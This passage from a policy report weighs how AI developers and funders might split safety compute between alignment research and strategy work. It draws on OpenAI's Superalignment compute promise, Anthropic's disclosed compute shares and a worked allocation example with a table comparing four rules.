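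OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. According to Kahn's sources, the team got far less than 20 percent in the regular budgets, and senior managers routinely refused its extra requests. Most of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. One source said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute."

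The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing before disbanding it and still been on schedule. That schedule would also have been poor for safety. In Gan's baseline, a lab should devote more compute to safety early on, relative to what it gives customers, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer.

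The words "secured to date" fixed the amount at the July 2023 level. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20 percent of one year's total is only 2.5 percent of the total three years later.

The team did produce some research, including the work on weak-to-strong generalization that Claude agents later extended. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

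OpenAI moved the remaining researchers, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI described this as folding them into its broader research arm. Safety researchers may well get more done when they sit with the people who build the models. But it's harder to tell whether the company has cut their compute once it is part of a larger budget.

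### What developers and funders have disclosed

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development in the week of July 13–20, 2026. AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of that compute. If AI did the same share of safety work as of other research, automated safety work used roughly 0.7 percent of that compute.

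In Gan's baseline, safety gets 5 percent of all compute and capability research gets 50 percent, so safety gets about 9 percent of research compute. Anthropic's figure is a third lower, and far below the one third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues, whom Gan cites, wanted companies to spend on safety and ethical use in 2024.

A single week may be unrepresentative, and a low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean little effort. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. This is even more true of strategy work, which needs no training runs.

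Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some frontier training and introduced new monitoring, which by the company's published figure increases compute use by about 20 percent. This monitoring checks running systems for bad behavior, so it is neither alignment research nor strategy work. The figure is unrelated to the 2023 promise.

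Other figures are scarce because companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute, as Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. At Anthropic's 6 percent, a company with that budget would spend $300 million a year on safety compute.

With so little data on compute, some people count publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety came mostly from its output around 2023.

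Readers found serious problems with the count. One pointed out in the online discussion that it had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research. Another objected that the relevant measure is safety's share of work on frontier language models, and that companies publish little of that work. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of ordinary science, which lowers safety's share of its papers without reducing the amount of safety research it does. Finke agreed to redo the count with the alignment blog, but more complete lists of publications would still omit work that companies keep private.

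None of these figures separates strategy work from alignment research, and future disclosures may not either. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest a way to classify companies' compute that treats activities using very little of it as negligible. Most strategy work would fall into that category, though the approach makes sense for measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its numbers (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Those evaluators could report how many AI workers do each kind of safety work, which would reveal more about the split than shares of compute would.

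According to Cotra, Open Philanthropy made two requests for proposals in late 2023, one for benchmarks for AI agents and one for other ways to measure AI's impact, such as surveys and controlled trials. It granted $25 million for the benchmarks and $2 million to $3 million for the rest, which included a panel of experts and superforecasters who predict AI progress. This report counts the benchmarks as alignment research and the panel as strategy work. The second request had attracted far fewer applicants, so a funder's split can depend on who applies as much as on what it thinks is important.

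### Paying for AI workers instead of salaries

More than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries, but Cotra thinks AI labor might replace salaries as a funder's main expense within a few years. Wiblin asked whether that might mean holding billions of dollars until crunch time and then spending them very quickly, and she agreed that it might.

Cotra wants funders to start preparing before crunch time. She suggests that they repeatedly test whether AI can do their grantees' work and track their AI spending separately. A funder that expects crunch time in six years can then check whether that spending is growing fast enough.

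She also suggests moving money toward whatever AI does well. If AI turned out to be very good at mathematics, for example, a funder could support more mathematical safety research. This is good advice when one kind of safety research can replace another. Applying it to alignment and strategy work could be a mistake if the two are complements, because the money would go to the work that is already plentiful.

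People will probably remain a large expense. Paying experts $150 an hour to judge all the macrostrategy memos in the earlier example would add $62.5 million to the $100 million for AI labor, or 38 percent of the total. Good AI judges would reduce this cost, but it would rise sixfold if each memo took an hour to assess.

A bigger worry is that a funder waiting for better models may not be able to buy them. Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of one another when crunch time begins, and competition should then make them sell their best models to anyone who can pay. But the gaps between companies could widen later, which would weaken the pressure to sell.

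Grantmaking is also slow. At Open Philanthropy, a fairly junior employee usually found a project and persuaded a manager, who persuaded someone more senior, and so on up, sometimes through four layers. Cotra said nobody would trust a junior employee to start a billion-dollar decision, and she didn't know what the right process would be. Wiblin imagined donors hesitating because they feared spending $10 billion on a false alarm.

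The decision would be easier if AI had already taken over much of the funder's own work, because the staff would know from experience how good the AI was. Cotra worries more about AI that is excellent at a few kinds of research but poor at grantmaking. Her 45 or so colleagues who work on AI would then have to commit enormous sums to AI that was little use in their own jobs.

Forethought's proposal to arrange compute and priority access to new models in advance would help with both problems, because the slow decisions would come early. For chips, such a contract is fairly ordinary. Reserving 20 million hours on H100 chips at $2.35 an hour would cost $47 million. If the price then doubled, the funder would save $47 million, and if it halved, the funder would have overpaid by $23.5 million.

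Access to models is harder to guarantee. A company has the strongest reason to break its promise when its model is far ahead, and by then it might be willing to pay damages instead. The Superalignment episode suggests that the contract should specify at least the amount of compute, the months and the models, because "priority access" alone would be as open to interpretation as "20 percent" was.

### Four rules for dividing the compute

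An example helps compare possible rules. Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI workers for safety and a funder has $500 million. The example assumes that:

- The workers run around the clock for a year at $4 an hour, including their experiments, so they are worth about $350 million.
- The funder spends its money in the same year at the same prices.
- Both want the same outcome, and nobody else does any useful work.
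- The exponents are 0.3 for alignment and 0.1 for strategy, as before.

The best division of the combined $850 million is then 75 percent (about $638 million) for alignment and 25 percent (about $213 million) for strategy. The last column of the table shows how much lower the chance of a good outcome is in each row than under this division.

| Rule, if both follow it | Developer's workers on strategy | Funder's spending on strategy | Loss |
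|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all to alignment (95%) | 500 | $25 million | 9% |
| Fixed minimum for strategy (10%), with the rest to alignment | 1,000 | $50 million | 4% |
| Equal marginal returns | 500 | $195 million | None |
| Staged schedule with triggers | 1,000 for four months, then 250 | $195 million in three stages | None, ignoring timing |

**Giving nearly all safety compute to alignment research** works for the developer as long as the funder follows a different rule. If both follow this one, strategy work gets only a fifth of the best amount. The rule also leaves the developer dependent on outside analysts who can't see its unreleased models.

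A fixed minimum share for strategy work loses little if strategy's true exponent is very low, and it limits the loss if the exponent is high. If the exponent is only 0.02, giving strategy 10 percent loses 0.3 percent of the possible value. If it is 0.3, giving strategy 10 percent loses 26 percent, but giving it 5 percent would lose 39 percent. Gan's model offers some indirect support for simple rules. In that model, committing to constant shares before anyone knows how well safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also advances capabilities, as some alignment research does.

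A minimum is also easier to enforce than a judgment about returns, and it would protect a strategy team from the kind of quarterly refusals Superalignment faced. The main danger is that a developer could meet the minimum by relabeling lobbying or forecasts of its own sales as strategy work, so it would have to say which work counts and let outsiders inspect that work.

Under the rule of **equal marginal returns**, each organization moves compute until the last dollar does equal good in both kinds of work. This sets the total for each kind of work but not how the two organizations divide it. Both could use a 75/25 split and reach the same totals, but 2,500 of the developer's workers would then do strategy work, some of which outsiders wouldn't trust. In the table, the developer assigns only 500 workers to strategy, for decisions that depend on private information. The funder does the rest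 of the strategy work, which takes 39 percent of its budget.

Poor access to models increases that share. If the funder's money bought only half as much of both kinds of work, the funder should spend $265 million on strategy, or 53 percent. The developer's workers would then do a larger part of the total work, and nearly all of their work is on alignment, so the funder would have to put a larger share of its money into strategy to balance them.

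Nobody can measure these returns. A developer sees its alignment scores improve every week but may never learn whether a forecast changed a minister's mind. Managers who try to follow the rule will probably end up favoring the work that has scores.

In the example's staged schedule, the developer has 1,000 workers on strategy until AI triples the pace of its research labor, which happens after four months, and 250 after that. The funder spends $100 million before the same trigger, including $60 million on strategy. It then releases $300 million, including $105 million for strategy, while the best models are still on sale. It holds back the last $100 million in case a government becomes ready to negotiate, and plans to spend $30 million of that on strategy. The totals are the same as under equal marginal returns, but more of the strategy work comes early enough to affect decisions.

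The trigger has to be something the organization can't quietly redefine. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies give safety a quarter of their compute once AI reaches 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent comes from a loose comparison with safety spending at nuclear plants, but a score that an outside organization calculates is a better trigger than a company's own judgment. It works only if companies report scores for unreleased models, which Cotra would like them to do every three months.

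A staged schedule suits the funder better than the developer. The funder's board can approve each release of money in advance, so nobody has to get a billion-dollar grant through four layers of management during crunch time. A developer can already move its workers in a week, and the bigger risk is that it will be tempted to abandon the schedule when a competitor gets close. A fixed minimum that outsiders can check protects against this better, even if it is set slightly too high or too low.

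The funder also has to avoid giving the developer an excuse to cut its own strategy work. If the funder announces that it will pay for strategy work, the developer may move its last 500 strategy workers to alignment. The funder could replace their labor for about $17.5 million, but its analysts would lack the private information that made those 500 worth keeping. The funder could support the developer's alignment research only if the developer keeps those workers or shares that information with independent analysts.
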